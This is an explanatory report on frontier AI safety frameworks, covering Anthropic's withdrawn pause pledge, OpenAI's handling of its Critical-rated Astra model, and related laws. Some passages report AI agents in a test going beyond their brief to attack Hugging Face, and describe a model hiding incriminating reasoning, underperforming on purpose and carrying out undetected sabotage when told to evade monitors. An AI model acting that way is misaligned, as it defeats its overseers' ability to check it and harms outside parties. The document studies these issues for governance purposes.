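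The reviewers especially criticized companies for retreating from earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. It also asked Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Some features of the index are reasons to read it with caution. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own survey, neither of which makes a model safer. But both indicators belong to the domain on information sharing, so they don't affect the framework grades. More strangely, Z.ai received a D- for its safety framework without having published one. The institute says this grade largely reflects China's regulatory environment.

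Both ratings put Anthropic first, but they are not independent, because the index's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. The marks also differ widely, with Anthropic getting 34 percent from SaferAI and a B- from the index. SaferAI compares companies with a demanding ideal, while the index lets its panel decide the standard. The order of the companies is therefore more informative than the marks, and neither scale defines the mark at which a framework would be sufficient.

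Parts of both assessments are also out of date because companies have since revised their frameworks. At the end of 2025, METR listed Anthropic's policy at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at 3.0, so SaferAI's scores for these companies predate the 2026 texts, as do its scores for Meta and xAI. OpenAI's version 2 was already in force, which makes its score the least outdated of the five. The index was published late enough to cover most of the changes, but not Anthropic's July version.

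It is hard to guess how SaferAI would rate Anthropic now. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework added regular risk reports and rules for outside review, which should raise its governance score. But Anthropic also dropped the specific lists of required controls for future models, which it had found too rigid, and replaced them with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is contained. That change should lower its score on specifying safeguards in advance.

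### The case that the frameworks imply too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a company could raise its score on many of these criteria and still overlook the most important danger. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but it presents their own views and not those of the institute as a whole.

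They argue that the frameworks list particular dangers and guard against each, when companies should estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the benefits. That total would have to include the chances that a company fails to foresee a dangerous ability, fails to detect one, or lacks an adequate safeguard.

The chances of failure at each step add up. If a company foresees 90 percent of dangerous abilities, detects 90 percent of those in time, and has a working safeguard for 90 percent of what it detects, it deals with only 73 percent of dangerous abilities overall. Readers of a framework that describes these steps without giving figures would not know about the other 27 percent.

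Much of Collman and colleagues' evidence comes from the frameworks' wording, and they repeatedly insert a missing "we believe" into quotations. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote about protections for models "reaching" a critical level, but it can only protect models that it believes have reached one. The distinction matters because a test shows the least a model can do, and someone else may later get the model to do more. If a company treats its test result as the most the model can do, it will apply its safeguards too late.

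Their best example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same document, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, but its limited understanding of persuasion was no reason to think that danger was small.

They point out that more mature industries assume they have missed something. Oil companies distinguish known risks, which managers have either signed off on or planned for, from unknown ones, and investigate near misses to identify the unknown ones. NASA often publishes its estimated chance of disaster and the level at which it would halt.

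The five documents they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025. All five companies have since replaced them, so some of the criticism no longer applies. For example, Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic must now assess overall risk in its reports and explain why the benefits justify it, which is close to what the critics wanted.

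The complaint about numbers has held up better. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long, organised argument about misaligned models. It claims, among other things, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, and it lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. But it states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". Some readers would take that to mean one chance in twenty and others one in ten thousand. Almost everyone would find a one-in-twenty chance of global catastrophe intolerable, while one in ten thousand might be open to debate.

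Collman and colleagues go further and say it is no coincidence that companies leave out the numbers, since honest estimates would discourage investors and alarm politicians. Companies do have that incentive, but the texts aren't proof that they acted on it, because a company that didn't know what number to give would write much the same document.

### Are the standards fair?

AI risk management is only a few years old, and SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. This explanation is most convincing for risk analysis, where even the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. It is least convincing for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent but the median is 20 percent. Companies can appoint a risk officer or give internal auditors a role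 without any new discovery about AI. The field's youth may explain why Anthropic scored 34 percent instead of 90, but it doesn't explain why most companies do so much less than their competitors already do.

Aviation and nuclear power have decades of failures to learn from. If one pump fails on one flight in 10,000, and a separate backup pump is equally reliable, engineers can estimate that both will fail on one flight in 100 million, because they have counted pump failures and checked that the pumps fail independently. AI developers have no such count for catastrophes. Their safeguards may also fail together, since a model that recognises tests could mislead both the evaluators and the staff who monitor it. An AI company would therefore have no basis for claiming a one-in-100-million risk today.

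So it would be unreasonable to demand that kind of precision, but the lack of data doesn't justify lower standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists several ways AI is harder to manage than older technologies. Some harms could be irreversible, abilities can appear before safeguards do, and the systems may hide what they can do. Older industries became safer by studying their accidents, but an AI developer may not survive its first one to learn from it. Even an estimate with a wide range would let outsiders see when a company had raised the risk it was willing to accept.

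The last reply is that the scores rate documents rather than what companies do, as SaferAI's researchers acknowledge. They checked whether the frameworks contained commitments, not how good the commitments were or whether companies kept them, and some of the scoring was subjective. A careful company may score lower than a careless one with a better-written framework. The index covers more of what companies do, but much of its evidence comes from the companies themselves.

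Even so, a framework's wording limits how well anyone can judge whether the company followed it. If xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision, an investigator with full access to its records could describe what xAI did but not show that it had broken its framework. By contrast, METR could disagree with Anthropic about an early warning threshold because Anthropic had written one down.

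## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026, having never paused under it. The company said it did so because competitors had not bound themselves in the same way, governments had done little, and it often couldn't determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

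### How the promise worked

In its first policy, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for models that had not reached a dangerous threshold. ASL-3 was stricter and meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, later explaining that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

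The promise to pause came from one sentence of the 2023 policy, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling means training models with more compute and data to make them more capable. The promise covered training as well as release, so Anthropic could not simply have kept scaling in private while its safeguards caught up.

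*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the promise had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

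### Earlier retreats

The October 2024 revision followed a review in which Anthropic found it had missed some of its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and in one field the tests did not establish the required sixfold buffer in scaling. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer, which Anthropic could not measure with confidence.

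In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time it built models at the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3 without having to define the tests for ASL-4 first. That month it also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made that change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

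By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would oblige Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On February 10, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the decision took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

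The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the obligation. Drafts of a new policy had circulated inside the company for months, and Anthropic had chosen to publish a report on the sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 anyway. Even so, Anthropic dropped the obligation just as it was becoming less confident that the obligation didn't apply.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lowered the standard the company starts from. Anthropic now raises that standard if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead, whereas before 2026 it started from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less. Existing safeguards stayed in place. The largest loss was in future security, because protection against theft by foreign states became a recommendation to the whole industry.

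Anthropic offered more openness in place of the pause. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates, and grades its own progress. One goal was to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, ahead of the January 1, 2027 target. This is some evidence that public goals can drive safety work, although Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching and judged the result itself.

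Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its staff use. It has to acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, but it doesn't then have to stop. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME*, in comments Mowshowitz quotes, that he liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

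Anthropic began piloting outside reviews of these reports before its policy required any. Scrutiny inside the company, however, has narrowed. Version 3.0 of the policy gave all regular-clearance staff the unredacted reports, partly so that they could object if Anthropic redacted too much from the public version. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to give the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees.

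### When Anthropic must still delay

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two cases. The first is if it has a "highly capable" model and is well ahead, and this promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is if all its close competitors have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Both promises are in an appendix on competitors. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

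Anthropic doesn't have to pause if several companies are at similar stages of AI development and one of them is careless, which is when competition is most likely to make everyone cut corners.

According to Zinner, Anthropic announced in November that it had met its automated research threshold. That might satisfy half of the first condition, which includes highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which still seems unattainable while OpenAI's best model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index.

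The revisions of April and May 2026 did not restore a duty to pause. On April 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added the line about strongly considering a pause in other cases, and the company described the addition as a clarification. On April 29, the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review.

On May 26, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold is now harder to cross in one respect, because a model has to substitute for scarce specialists rather than just help a team significantly. It is also easier to cross in another, because the weapon only has to threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, when previously the harm had to be far worse.

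### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive telling *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Every developer can use this argument. If each of five companies goes ahead because the other four will, all five go ahead, and each can say that it added little to the risk. The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what rivals or governments do. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted collective action. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, expected a pause to make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and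 hire. Neither side can cite a long pause by a leading developer as evidence.

Another reason was that Anthropic found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution, but it had no clear finding that could persuade others to act.

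The higher safety levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that RAND's top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to meet the next levels' requirements in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

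Williams and Freund report a further justification for dropping the rule. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could bring huge costs or a pause, so staff had an incentive to conclude that it fell just short. This is a serious flaw, but it affects any company that decides when its own rule applies, so it is an equally good reason to keep the rule and let outsiders decide.

Anthropic says that the US federal government had moved slowly on regulation and cared more about competitiveness than safety. Williams and Freund agree that the political climate was difficult, but argue that a company that thinks only collective action will work should campaign harder for it than Anthropic did. They also think Anthropic could have kept more promises of its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain level.

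### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

Some of that impression came from Anthropic's staff. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic of the first policy that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and quoted the sentence about scaling. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed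 hackers.

Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, accepted that much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements about it had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgment that deserved criticism, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

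The escape clause is only a partial defence. It applied when another developer reached a threshold first without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic itself may be the first to do so. The company used its right to amend the policy, but people who relied on the promise have good reason to say it broke its word.

Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but still held the company accountable for making it. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to admit the change early than to break the promise when it mattered, but he now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had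 never thought a pause was likely.

### Can one company's promise hold under competition?

The episode is weaker evidence against such promises than it first appears, because Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. In version 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of a forecast, when it could have kept the promise and waited to see whether the forecast came true or the escape clause applied.

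Competition also explains only some of Anthropic's reasons. A company with no rivals would still struggle to interpret biology tests or keep out state hackers, but it could wait without falling behind. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, rival models' time horizons would roughly triple during a six-month pause.

Anthropic kept one expensive promise despite having rivals. When it could no longer rule out that a model would help make biological weapons, it activated ASL-3 and built filters that it had to maintain across its products, though it relaxed part of the security standard that same month. It could pay for these measures and keep selling its models, whereas meeting the next levels could have stopped its main business for an unknown length of time. Competition doesn't rule out every delay, either. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models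 to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

Retreats by other companies make competition a more convincing explanation. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. But the four companies' retreats aren't independent, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may have treated its retreat as permission for their own.

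The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a company is unlikely to keep a promise it can rewrite alone if it expects to sacrifice a lot by keeping it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company had to agree to version 3.0, and the only immediate penalty was criticism. Anthropic has never made a promise to pause that required an outsider's consent to change, so we can't tell from its record whether it would have kept one.

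## What did OpenAI's framework do when a model reached its highest danger level?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without having to act on it. OpenAI's framework still contained a similar promise in August 2026, when staff concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the level at which development was supposed to stop. OpenAI paused some training, continued other work under tighter security, and released the model on September 3, two days after rating it Critical.

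### What High and Critical require

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without a person |
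| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

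OpenAI may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High for cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI could resume development once it had written that standard, although another passage requires working safeguards during development.

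OpenAI had not written that standard when it published version 2. Its appendix of example safeguards covers only High models, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards specified no level of assurance and so committed the company to little.

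Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. For example, if the other developer's filter stopped 40 percent of attempted attacks and OpenAI's stopped 90 percent, OpenAI could weaken its filter to stop only 50 percent and still be more protective.

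Having to announce the change is a useful constraint, but rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without an announcement. The company's Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other developers' releases when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose how much that risk influenced its judgment. OpenAI's August and September posts about Astra don't mention the clause on rivals.

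### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating required. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

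The framework's text only weakly supports this reading. It mentions cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI could also have met the requirement by showing through tests that the model couldn't act autonomously. However, OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for this, as Gallagher points out in the Midas Project's account of the dispute, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Without such a test, the fact that the model had not shown long-range autonomy is poor evidence that it lacked it.

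Gallagher adds that no independent body could settle the question before the release. OpenAI therefore decided what its rule meant, and customers were already using the model when outsiders began to argue about the rule.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a large test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. About 1,200 of the AI agents in the test coordinated with one another, though OpenAI had intended them to work separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement on the incident that it had left its production safeguards off to measure the models' full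 abilities.

OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the attack's peak between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

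Several safety experts thought the models had already met the Critical definition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked directly. The Midas Project's founder thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but also saw room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face would qualify. The founder also noted that these agents had worked on their own for days, which was the ability OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

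OpenAI continued to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the prototype never received that rating either. A halt would have made little difference to the prototype, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. But rating the prototype would have shown whether OpenAI had built a Critical model without recognising it.

The framework was also poorly suited to this kind of accident. It calls for testing a version of a model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker might obtain one. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it can make a model most dangerous during the test. The misalignment safeguards for High models apply to "large-scale internal deployment", and it isn't clear whether a test counts as deployment.

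OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every activity in which models used tools. OpenAI later said, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards in July but had not applied them to the test.

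### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but after the investigators raised questions about gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them more data.

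The inquiry's terms were still narrow. OpenAI limited it to events between June 26 and July 13, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry also did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs. None of the seven questions the researchers set out to answer was about whether OpenAI had followed its framework or whether either model was Critical.

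Wijk and colleagues could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI had the right to redact any other non-public information. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

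The three investigators couldn't run the prototype. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions on the investigation and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

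### Astra from warning to release

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

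On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra projects were also waiting to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

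Under the new monitoring, detectors inspected a model's internal activity and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. The most serious alerts went to staff, who were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

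In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that has reached Critical, but OpenAI stopped only part of Astra's development. From August 7 until September 1, the company held only that Astra might have reached Critical. For a model OpenAI expects to become Critical, the framework requires "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had also concluded that the safeguards were ready, so by its own account it never had to stop everything.

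The evidence may simply have arrived in that order. But a company could use the same sequence to avoid a halt, by confirming a Critical rating only when it is ready to release the model. Companies could close this loophole by treating a model as Critical as soon as they can't rule out that rating. OpenAI did something similar in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. In August, it applied its strictest security rules to Astra because the model might be Critical, but it did not apply the full halt.

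It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the framework caused. In a September post, OpenAI said that the two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure. In August, though, the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. OpenAI's posts don't give the date the pause began. If it began in July, the Hugging Face attack led to it, rather than the Critical threshold. The August 7 restrictions were more clearly a result of the framework, because OpenAI imposed them the day after its assessment of Astra.

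Two weeks is also short, about an eighth of the time that general time horizons take to double at METR's November rate.

### Could OpenAI judge its own safeguards?

OpenAI argues that the process worked as intended. It published its first framework in December 2023, well before models had these abilities, so that it could plan for them. It compares its handling of Astra with June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. This time its tests found a dangerous ability before release, and it warned the public within a day. It says it then accepted "great cost and delays" to make its research systems more secure.

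This is a good argument about detection and delay, since OpenAI did hold back its largest training run. Astra also appears to have been safer than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed to tempt models into attacking the systems around them, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to do so 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

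It is harder to tell from these figures whether the safeguards were sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the September 1 post gives none for refusals. If an attacker had ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one would work 59 percent of the time. Real tricks are not independent, and OpenAI has filters and account checks outside the model that should stop some of them. Without a pass mark or a figure for all the protections together, readers can't tell whether Astra's improvement was enough.

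Monitoring, another main safeguard, became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI emphasised that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide.

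The same document reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better alignment. But if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could instead be because Astra is better at leaving things out of that reasoning.

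OpenAI's leaders made the final decision. They appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. Outside testers tried to get past Astra's safeguards, but the framework did not require any outsider to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. The results of the British government's cyber tests of Astra came out three months after the release, and those tests did not cover the safeguards.

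There is also some doubt about who at OpenAI was doing this work. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI could much more easily show that Astra was dangerous than that its safeguards were sufficient. One successful attack on a well-protected system is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but even after many failed attempts to get past a filter, the next one might succeed. OpenAI had to judge how much of that uncertainty to accept, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

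### The promised rewrite

OpenAI said on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document mostly from 2023.

OpenAI had not published the new version of its framework by early December. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would address the largest gap the July attack exposed, but OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, is not a new version of the framework but describes how the company currently contains models during research, tests their alignment before internal use and protects them after release.

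The similarly named Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published earlier, in May, doesn't fill the gap either. It explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It has since given that rating to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the framework's latest published version still contains no standard for Critical safeguards.

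## Do laws and government agreements close the gaps?

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The next month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by ignoring its own framework. New York and the European Union have passed related rules. These laws still leave companies much of the choice about how strict their frameworks should be, and the bill in Congress that would do most to change this is not yet law.

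The table compares the main laws and agreements. The thresholds in the second column are amounts of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Instrument | Covers | Duties before training, internal use or release | Who checks | Penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | None before training. Summaries of internal-use risk to the state. Published framework, and a report at release | State attorney general; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
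| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California | A new state office and the attorney general; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 operations, and smaller ones that officials designate | Notice to the European Commission on reaching the threshold. Risk assessment and mitigation. Under the Code, a framework and a report before release | European AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
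| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls during training and deployment | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Models above 10^26 operations; strictest duties for the very largest companies | Registration before development. Published framework. Regular outside assessments, including of internal use | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |

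### A duty to keep one's own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to CalMatters' digest of the law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and any outside involvement at each release. The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

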